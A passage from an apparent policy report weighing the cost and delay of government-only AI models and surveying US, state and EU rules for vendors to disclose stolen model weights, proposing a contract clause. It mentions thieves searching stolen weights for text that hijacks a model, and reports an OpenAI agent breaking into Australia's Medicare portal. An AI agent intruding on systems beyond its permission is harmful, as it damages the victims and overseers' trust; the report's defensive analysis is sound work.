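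A model with no public version also has fewer testers. Hobbyists, researchers and criminals constantly try to break public chatbots, and developers can learn from their attempts. The staff of a few agencies would try far fewer unusual inputs, so a weakness could stay in a government model for years. The government would have to pay people to attack the model, and they would need security clearances if it was trained on secret data.

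Controlling the training data would help mostly after someone suspected a problem. With records like those of the Apertus team, investigators could trace a strange behaviour back to its source. The records can't show in advance that the data are clean, and there is too much data for a person to read. Reading 15 trillion tokens at five a second, without stopping, would take about 95,000 years.

### The cost of keeping pace

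Leading developers mostly don't publish how much computing they use to train their newest models, so the estimate below scales up from Apertus. The low case uses 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models. Almost no models exceeded it in 2024. The high case uses 10²⁷ operations to allow for growth since then.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the larger Apertus model would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads, once everything is set up. The table assumes the same chips and efficiency, and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

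| | Apertus (70 billion weights) | Lower case | Upper case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the final run | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| GPU-hours | 8.8 million | 131 million | 1.3 billion |
| Cost of the final run | $18 million | $263 million | $2.6 billion |
| Time on 4,096 GPUs | 90 days | 3.7 years | 37 years |
| GPUs needed to finish in 90 days | 4,096 | 61,000 | 610,000 |

Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 of these GPUs and was one of the ten most powerful in the world when the team measured it. Even the lower case would require almost six such machines.

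If experiments, failed runs, data, staff and later training together cost as much as the final training run, and the government trains one new base model a year, it would spend between about $500 million and $5 billion annually. Newer chips would reduce these figures because they do more computation per dollar, but very large runs usually lose some efficiency, which would raise them. The estimate excludes the cost of running the model for its users, which could easily exceed the cost of training it.

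The lower figure is not unreasonable for the United States. Licences at $15 a month for the 3.5 million federal employees counted by GSA would cost $630 million a year. But the lower figure is also well above the $293 million that the Energy Department set aside for its Genesis research teams. At the upper figure, the government would bear alone a cost that commercial developers spread over all their customers.

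Staff may be harder to find than money, because a government would be recruiting from the same small group as companies that pay much more. The Apertus report credits about 100 people for work on a model well short of the frontier. The project's engineers had to work with industry partners on a fault in the chips' driver software and another in the Linux operating system that crashed machines. In a classified programme, those outside specialists would also need clearances.

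### How far behind it would be

Suppose a government already has the chips and staff, and starts building a model to match a commercial one released that day. The final training run takes three months, as it would for Apertus, and later training and testing take another three. If security vetting then takes seven months, as it did for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, officials get the new model 13 months after the public got the commercial one. If the platform is already authorized, the delay is about six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out roughly three months after federal agencies first got GPT-5.5, so at that pace the government's model would be two to four versions behind.

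The delay would be shorter if the government planned ahead instead of following each release, or if a commercial developer trained both models in parallel. It would be longer if the government had to rediscover methods that the companies keep secret. The Swiss team needed ten months to go from Apertus to Apertus 1.5, an improved version rather than an entirely new model. CSCS plans regular updates over the coming years (CSCS, 2026).

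Some offices could accept a year-old model for tasks such as summarizing letters. The delay matters much more for finding flaws in software, where an adversary may be using the newest commercial model. Staff who find the official model inferior may also use a public one without permission, and the agency is then using the shared model again without any of the controls.

### One official model for every agency

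After spending so much on an exclusive model, a government would be under pressure to have every agency use it. If they all did, the model would be a new single point of failure. In the earlier example, agencies are split equally among four commercial models, each with a 5% yearly risk of theft. The chance that every agency would be exposed in the same year is 1 in 160,000. With one official model at two sites, that chance is 2%, about 3,200 times as high. The average share of agencies exposed falls from 5% to 2%, but the 2% is optimistic because such a model would attract more capable thieves.

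Recovery would also be slow. When a commercial model fails, its customers can switch to a competitor's, but the agencies would have no second official model, and training a replacement would take at least the six months estimated above. They would have to pay to keep a commercial model tested and ready as a backup, so they would still have some of the dependence that the official model was meant to end.

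Separate models are much more affordable for a few narrow jobs. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that models built for one military purpose can outperform general ones at it. For roughly the $20 million that Arcee spent, a government could train a modest model to sort incoming messages on a classified network, and keep the weights at one or two sites. It would have to train the model from scratch, though. Ticino's translator is cheaper because it builds on Apertus, but anyone can download Apertus and practice attacks on it.

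## What vendors must tell government customers after a theft

If a model's weights are stolen, an agency can restrict its use of the model or switch to another only if it knows about the theft, and the developer will usually find out first. American and European laws and contract clauses already require companies to report many kinds of security incident. However, most were written with stolen data or physical harm in mind, and their definitions often don't cover a copied model.

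Suppose a developer's security staff notice on a Monday that a very large amount of data left its commercial cluster over the weekend. The developer uses this cluster to train its models and serve its business customers. The staff suspect that someone copied the current model's weights, but they can't prove it. The intruder touched no customer data and did not enter the separate government region, where a tax agency and a military staff both use the same model for unclassified work.

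| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Result in this case | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense clause 252.204-7012 | Incident affecting a system with controlled defense information, or critical logistics support | 72 hours | Defense Department | No report | In force |
| FedRAMP, older procedure | Suspected or confirmed loss affecting the cloud service's assets | 1 hour | Agencies, CISA, FedRAMP | Arguable | Some services may use it until 2027 |
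| FedRAMP, 2026 rules | Actual or likely effect on federal customer data | 15 minutes to 1 business day | Agencies, FedRAMP | Probably no report | Replacing the older procedure in stages |
| Acquisition proposal of 2023 | Actual or potential incident involving a product or the systems used to develop it | 8 hours | CISA, contracting officers | Report | Not in force |
| Acquisition proposal of June 2026 | Unauthorized access to controlled government information | 72 hours | The contracting agency | No report | Not in force |
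| Critical-infrastructure reporting law | Substantial incident | 72 hours | CISA | Probably a report, once the suspicion is firm | Not in force |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days | State emergency office | No report | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | State financial regulator | Very probably no report | In force from 1 January 2027 |
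| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident, which in the code includes exfiltration of weights | 5 days | EU AI Office | Report, if the developer has signed the code | In force |

The European code is the only rule in force that clearly leads to a report of the theft, and that report goes to EU officials in Brussels. No rule clearly requires the developer to warn government customers such as a tax agency or a military staff. Individual contracts may have stricter terms, but the Defense Department has published its contracts with the large developers only in heavily redacted form.

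### Duties that depend on the government's data

The Defense Department's standard clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. They must report even without proof of a theft, because the clause's definition of a cyber incident includes potential harm and its definition of a compromise includes cases where someone may have copied information. But the incident has to affect an unclassified system that handles controlled defense information, the information on that system, or support that the department has designated as critical for moving and sustaining its forces. The commercial cluster has no such information and provides no such support, so the clause doesn't require the developer to report a theft from it.

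The clause might cover a model trained specifically for the department, such as one tuned on controlled military manuals. It also applies to controlled information that a contractor develops while performing the contract, and its definition of technical information includes software. If the model is covered, the contractor would have to report its theft within three days. The clause would not require a report if someone stole the commercial model it was based on, even though the thief could use that model to prepare attacks on the military one.

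A companion clause for cloud services, 252.239-7010, requires contractors to report all cyber incidents related to the service in the contract. The department could argue that this includes theft of the model behind the service, but the developer could reply that nobody had touched the service itself. Contracting officers leave out the 7012 clause when they buy only off-the-shelf commercial items, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

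If the department did receive a report, it could share the information with bodies whose missions the incident might affect, so one report could in principle also reach the tax agency.

FedRAMP's deadlines are much shorter, but it has recently narrowed the duty to report. The older procedure, *Incident Communication*, gives a provider one hour to tell its agency customers, CISA and FedRAMP about any suspected or confirmed event that may compromise its service's assets. *Incident Communications Procedures*, a February 2026 version for the 20x route, also gave providers an hour to tell all agency customers. The developer could argue that the copy of the model on its commercial cluster isn't an asset of the government service, though this would be awkward to argue to an agency that runs an identical copy.

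FedRAMP's new *Incident Evaluation and Communication* rules require a provider to report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The provider then rates the possible impact on agencies from 1 to 5. For a service in Class D, which replaces the old High level, the provider has 15 minutes to send its first report for the three highest ratings and an hour for the others. For a Class B service, it has between six hours and one business day.

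The highest rating is for incidents likely to have a debilitating effect on more than one agency, which the theft of a shared model could have at worst. But a provider rates only incidents it has already found reportable. Since the theft involved no federal data, the provider would probably never rate it. It would have to report the theft only if the provider itself judged that a later attack on federal data was likely as a result.

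In April 2026 FedRAMP proposed a wider definition of "incident" that covered anything affecting a cloud service and no longer mentioned federal customer data. The final rules moved the restriction to federal customer data into the test for what a provider must report. Rev5 services, which include Claude for Government, can already adopt the new rules and must do so from January 2027, with a grace period until June. Until then, a tax agency could be entitled to a warning within the hour from one vendor but to no warning from another.

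Officials similarly narrowed a proposal for federal contractors. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would give contractors 72 hours to report unauthorized access to controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive data that includes Social Security numbers. A January 2025 draft gave them eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Ward & Berry's *The FAR Overhaul’s CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking* notes that the longer period gives contractors time to confirm that an incident qualifies. Neither draft would cover the stolen weights, which belong to the developer and contain no government information.

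### The contract rule proposed after SolarWinds

The US rule that best fits the scenario has been a proposal for three years. It resulted from a May 2021 executive order that called for better reporting of security incidents by federal contractors. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023), cites the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange attacks among its reasons.

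Under the proposal, contractors would have to report incidents on the systems they use to develop a product as well as those they use to provide it. At SolarWinds, the intruders put their backdoor into the software before the company shipped it, so a rule limited to customers' systems would have applied too late. For an AI developer, the equivalent system is the cluster where it trains its models. Contractors would have eight hours to report after discovering that an incident may have occurred. In the scenario, the developer would have to report on the Monday.

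Under the proposed clause, the vendor would report the incident to CISA and notify the contracting officers of the agencies with affected orders, then update its report every 72 hours until the problem was resolved. CISA would share the information with any contracting agency that the incident, or a vulnerability it revealed, might affect. The clause would go into all contracts, including those for off-the-shelf products.

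The proposal would also help agencies that get the model through another company. Subcontractors would have to tell both the main contractor and the company directly above them within eight hours, so a warning would not be delayed at each step. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, reached Claude through Andesite's security product and Amazon's cloud. It could have got a quick warning if its contract treated Amazon and Anthropic as subcontractors.

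Contractors would also have to keep security logs for 18 months, 12 of them in storage that allows quick access. Investigators could use these logs to determine whether the weights left the cluster. After an incident, CISA, the FBI and the contracting agency would get "full access" to the relevant systems and staff. For an AI developer, this could mean opening its research network to federal investigators. FedRAMP doesn't require that, and developers would probably resist it more than the other requirements.

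Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army’s Janus Program* (2026) reports that the rule had reached its final stage, with publication planned for September 2026. The final rule does not appear to have been published since, and it may differ from the proposal. If officials treat it like the draft on controlled information, they will extend the reporting deadline to 72 hours and no longer require vendors to report suspected incidents. The longer deadline would do little harm after a theft of model weights, since a thief needs time to find a useful attack. Exempting suspected incidents would do much more harm, because a developer may never be able to confirm that someone copied a file.

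### Reports that go to a regulator

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but companies still don't have to report under it. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026), CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

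As proposed, the rule covers companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology. They would have to report a "substantial" incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. The theft of a leading model's weights is a loss of confidentiality, and a developer would find it hard to argue that the loss was not substantial. But the proposed definition requires that information be in actual jeopardy, so on the Monday the developer could still say that it only suspected a theft. Once the developer reported the theft, CISA would have to decide whom to warn. CISA says it uses such reports to "warn potential targets", but it would first have to find out which agencies run the model.

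California's AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury". Developers therefore do not have to report a theft under this provision if it has not yet killed or injured anyone. The other kinds of critical safety incident are catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, none of which covers such a theft.

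The law sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this applies only if the incident already counts as a critical safety incident. Read literally, it would cover a theft that had injured one hospital patient and endangered others, but not one that had not yet injured anyone, even if it was about to. Even in the first case, the developer would have to realize that an odd answer from the hospital's assistant was connected to the theft.

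A report to the California office wouldn't necessarily help other users of the model. After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, the state may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests and doesn't require the developer to notify customers. A hospital that uses the model could learn of the incident only indirectly, and the yearly public summary will be anonymous.

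New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a theft of weights if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. In the final version, legislators and the governor adopted most of California's wording, apparently including the condition about death or injury. Vendors must report thefts that meet the definition within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

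The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines such incidents by their consequences, which include death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance lists the exfiltration of model weights under serious cybersecurity breaches and gives the developer five days to send a first report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting a theft could argue that the code goes beyond the Act's definition.

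In the scenario, European officials could therefore learn by the weekend that a model American agencies use had been stolen, before any of those agencies knew. The AI Office has no duty to tell the US government.

### Two disclosures by OpenAI

These incidents show how a large vendor decided whom to tell about a breach, and when, although neither was a theft of weights.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing people familiar with the incident. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, reasoning that no customer or partner data had been stolen and that the hacker was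 a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

OpenAI's first reason closely matches the test FedRAMP now uses. The company's silence was defensible by that test because customers' files were safe. But a customer might still have wanted to know that an outsider had been reading the developers' technical discussions, since information from them can help someone plan a later theft. The 2023 acquisition proposal would probably require a federal vendor to report a similar breach today if employees used the messaging system to develop the product. The proposal also advises contractors not to send their notices over a messaging system that an intruder may be reading.

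In the second incident, in 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Even if it found out on the last day of August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired a week before it reported. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it found out on or after 26 August.

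In this case the vendor's own system was the intruder and the government was the victim, whether or not it was also a customer. A contract clause that protects only customers would not cover a victim that isn't one. A company needs some time to reconstruct what an agent did, but an early, incomplete warning would have let the portal's operators start searching their own logs.

The press revealed the first breach more than a year after OpenAI's staff heard of it, while OpenAI itself reported the second within weeks. This difference doesn't show that the company's practice has improved, because two incidents are too few and an intrusion into a government's portal is harder to treat as an internal matter than a breach of a company forum.

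### A clause for stolen weights

A government could close most of the gap by adding a disclosure clause to its contracts, without waiting for a new law. The clause could go in the rules that Congress has ordered under section 1513 for the Defense Department's AI purchases. It could also go in GSA's agreements, where it would reach most civilian agencies at once.

The clause would have to cover every copy of the weights held by the developer or its partners. Covering only the copy that serves the government would repeat the weakness of the existing rules. The clause would also need to cover models the developer has derived from the stolen one. Cloud providers and software firms that resell the model would have to pass the warning on, because the developer may not know who their customers are.

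| Stage | Trigger | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Signs of copying that its staff cannot explain within 72 hours | Exact versions affected, and models derived from them |
| Interim measures | Sent with the warning | Advice on which inputs and tools to restrict, closer monitoring, new filters where it can add them |
| Follow-up | Every two weeks | New evidence, or an all-clear with reasons |
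| Replacement | Theft confirmed or still likely after 30 days | A date for a changed model, test results, and a right to leave without penalty |

The deadlines are only suggestions. Seventy-two hours matches several existing rules and gives the vendor's staff time to rule out false alarms, such as a large transfer that was a scheduled backup. An eight-hour deadline would produce many more warnings without much benefit, since a thief will usually need more than three days to prepare an attack.

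Agencies need the exact version numbers to tell whether they are affected. Those that are can first switch off the uses that both read outsiders' text and can do serious damage, as suggested for an emergency removal. The military staff could stop loading foreign news reports into its assistant for a while, and the tax agency could have clerks approve refunds again.

A model that replaces a stolen one needs testing because a new version can keep an old weakness. The developer has the stolen model's weights, so it can search them for passages of text that hijack the model, much as the thief would, and then tell agencies how many still work on the replacement. This search wouldn't find everything the thief had found, but it would give an agency some evidence for choosing between the new version and a competitor's model.

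### False alarms, leaks and criminal inquiries

Companies usually object that reporting on suspicion would send agencies too many warnings. Commenters on the critical-infrastructure rule similarly complained that it would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Starks reports that the Aerospace Industries Association considers even 72 hours too short for reporting confirmed incidents under the June 2026 proposal and asked for 30 days.

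The repair depot example from the discussion of open-weight models shows how many false alarms an office could reasonably accept. The depot's form and $2,000 order limit cut the expected loss from ten malicious emails after a theft by $384,000, and took two and a half hours of a clerk's time each day. If the depot imposes the limit for two weeks after each warning and the clerk costs $50 an hour, each warning costs $1,750 in clerk time.

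Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of a real theft each year, and its staff also see ten harmless events a year that look like one. If it reports all of them, only about one warning in 500 is real, and the depot would spend roughly $877,000 on precautions for each real theft, more than twice what it saves. If the staff can explain nine of the ten harmless events within 72 hours, about one warning in 50 is real, and the cost falls to about $89,000. The depot breaks even at around one real warning in 220. All these figures are invented, and they assume that the malicious emails arrive during the two weeks. On these figures, a suspicion trigger seems affordable if the developer has a few days to check first and the interim measures are cheap. If the clause required agencies to switch the model off after every warning, it would take far fewer false alarms for the clause to cost more than it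 saves.

Requiring developers to report suspected thefts could also discourage them from looking for thefts. A company that monitors its cluster closely would have to send customers embarrassing notices, while one with few logs would seldom suspect anything. The clause would need a minimum standard for monitoring, such as the 18 months of logs in the 2023 proposal. It should also penalize late reporting rather than the theft itself.

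A warning sent to a hundred agencies and their contractors will probably leak, and a thief who hears of it may attack at once, before the agencies have restricted their models. Other attackers would gain little from the leak because they don't have the stolen weights. They would gain more from a leak about an unpatched software flaw, which would show any competent attacker where to look. The vendor can leave out how the intruder got in and which other agencies use the model, since agencies don't need either detail to protect themselves and both could help an attacker.

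Investigators may also want a delay if they suspect an employee, as in Linwei Ding's case at Google, because they may wish to watch that person for some weeks and a notice to customers could alert the suspect. The defense clause allows the department to share contractors' reports with law enforcement, but doesn't specify whether a criminal inquiry can delay a warning. Securities rules offer a model. Public companies in the United States must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the Attorney General can delay the disclosure for 30 days if it would endanger national security or public safety.

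A weight-theft clause could likewise allow a delay at the Justice Department's written request. But thirty days would be a long time for agencies to remain exposed without knowing it, when an office with a tested spare model might switch in two days. During the delay, the developer could quietly add filters to the services it controls, and CISA could tell agencies, without giving the reason, to restrict what their models may do. An agency may well guess why, but it would be protected in the meantime, and the suspect would not learn which company had noticed the theft.
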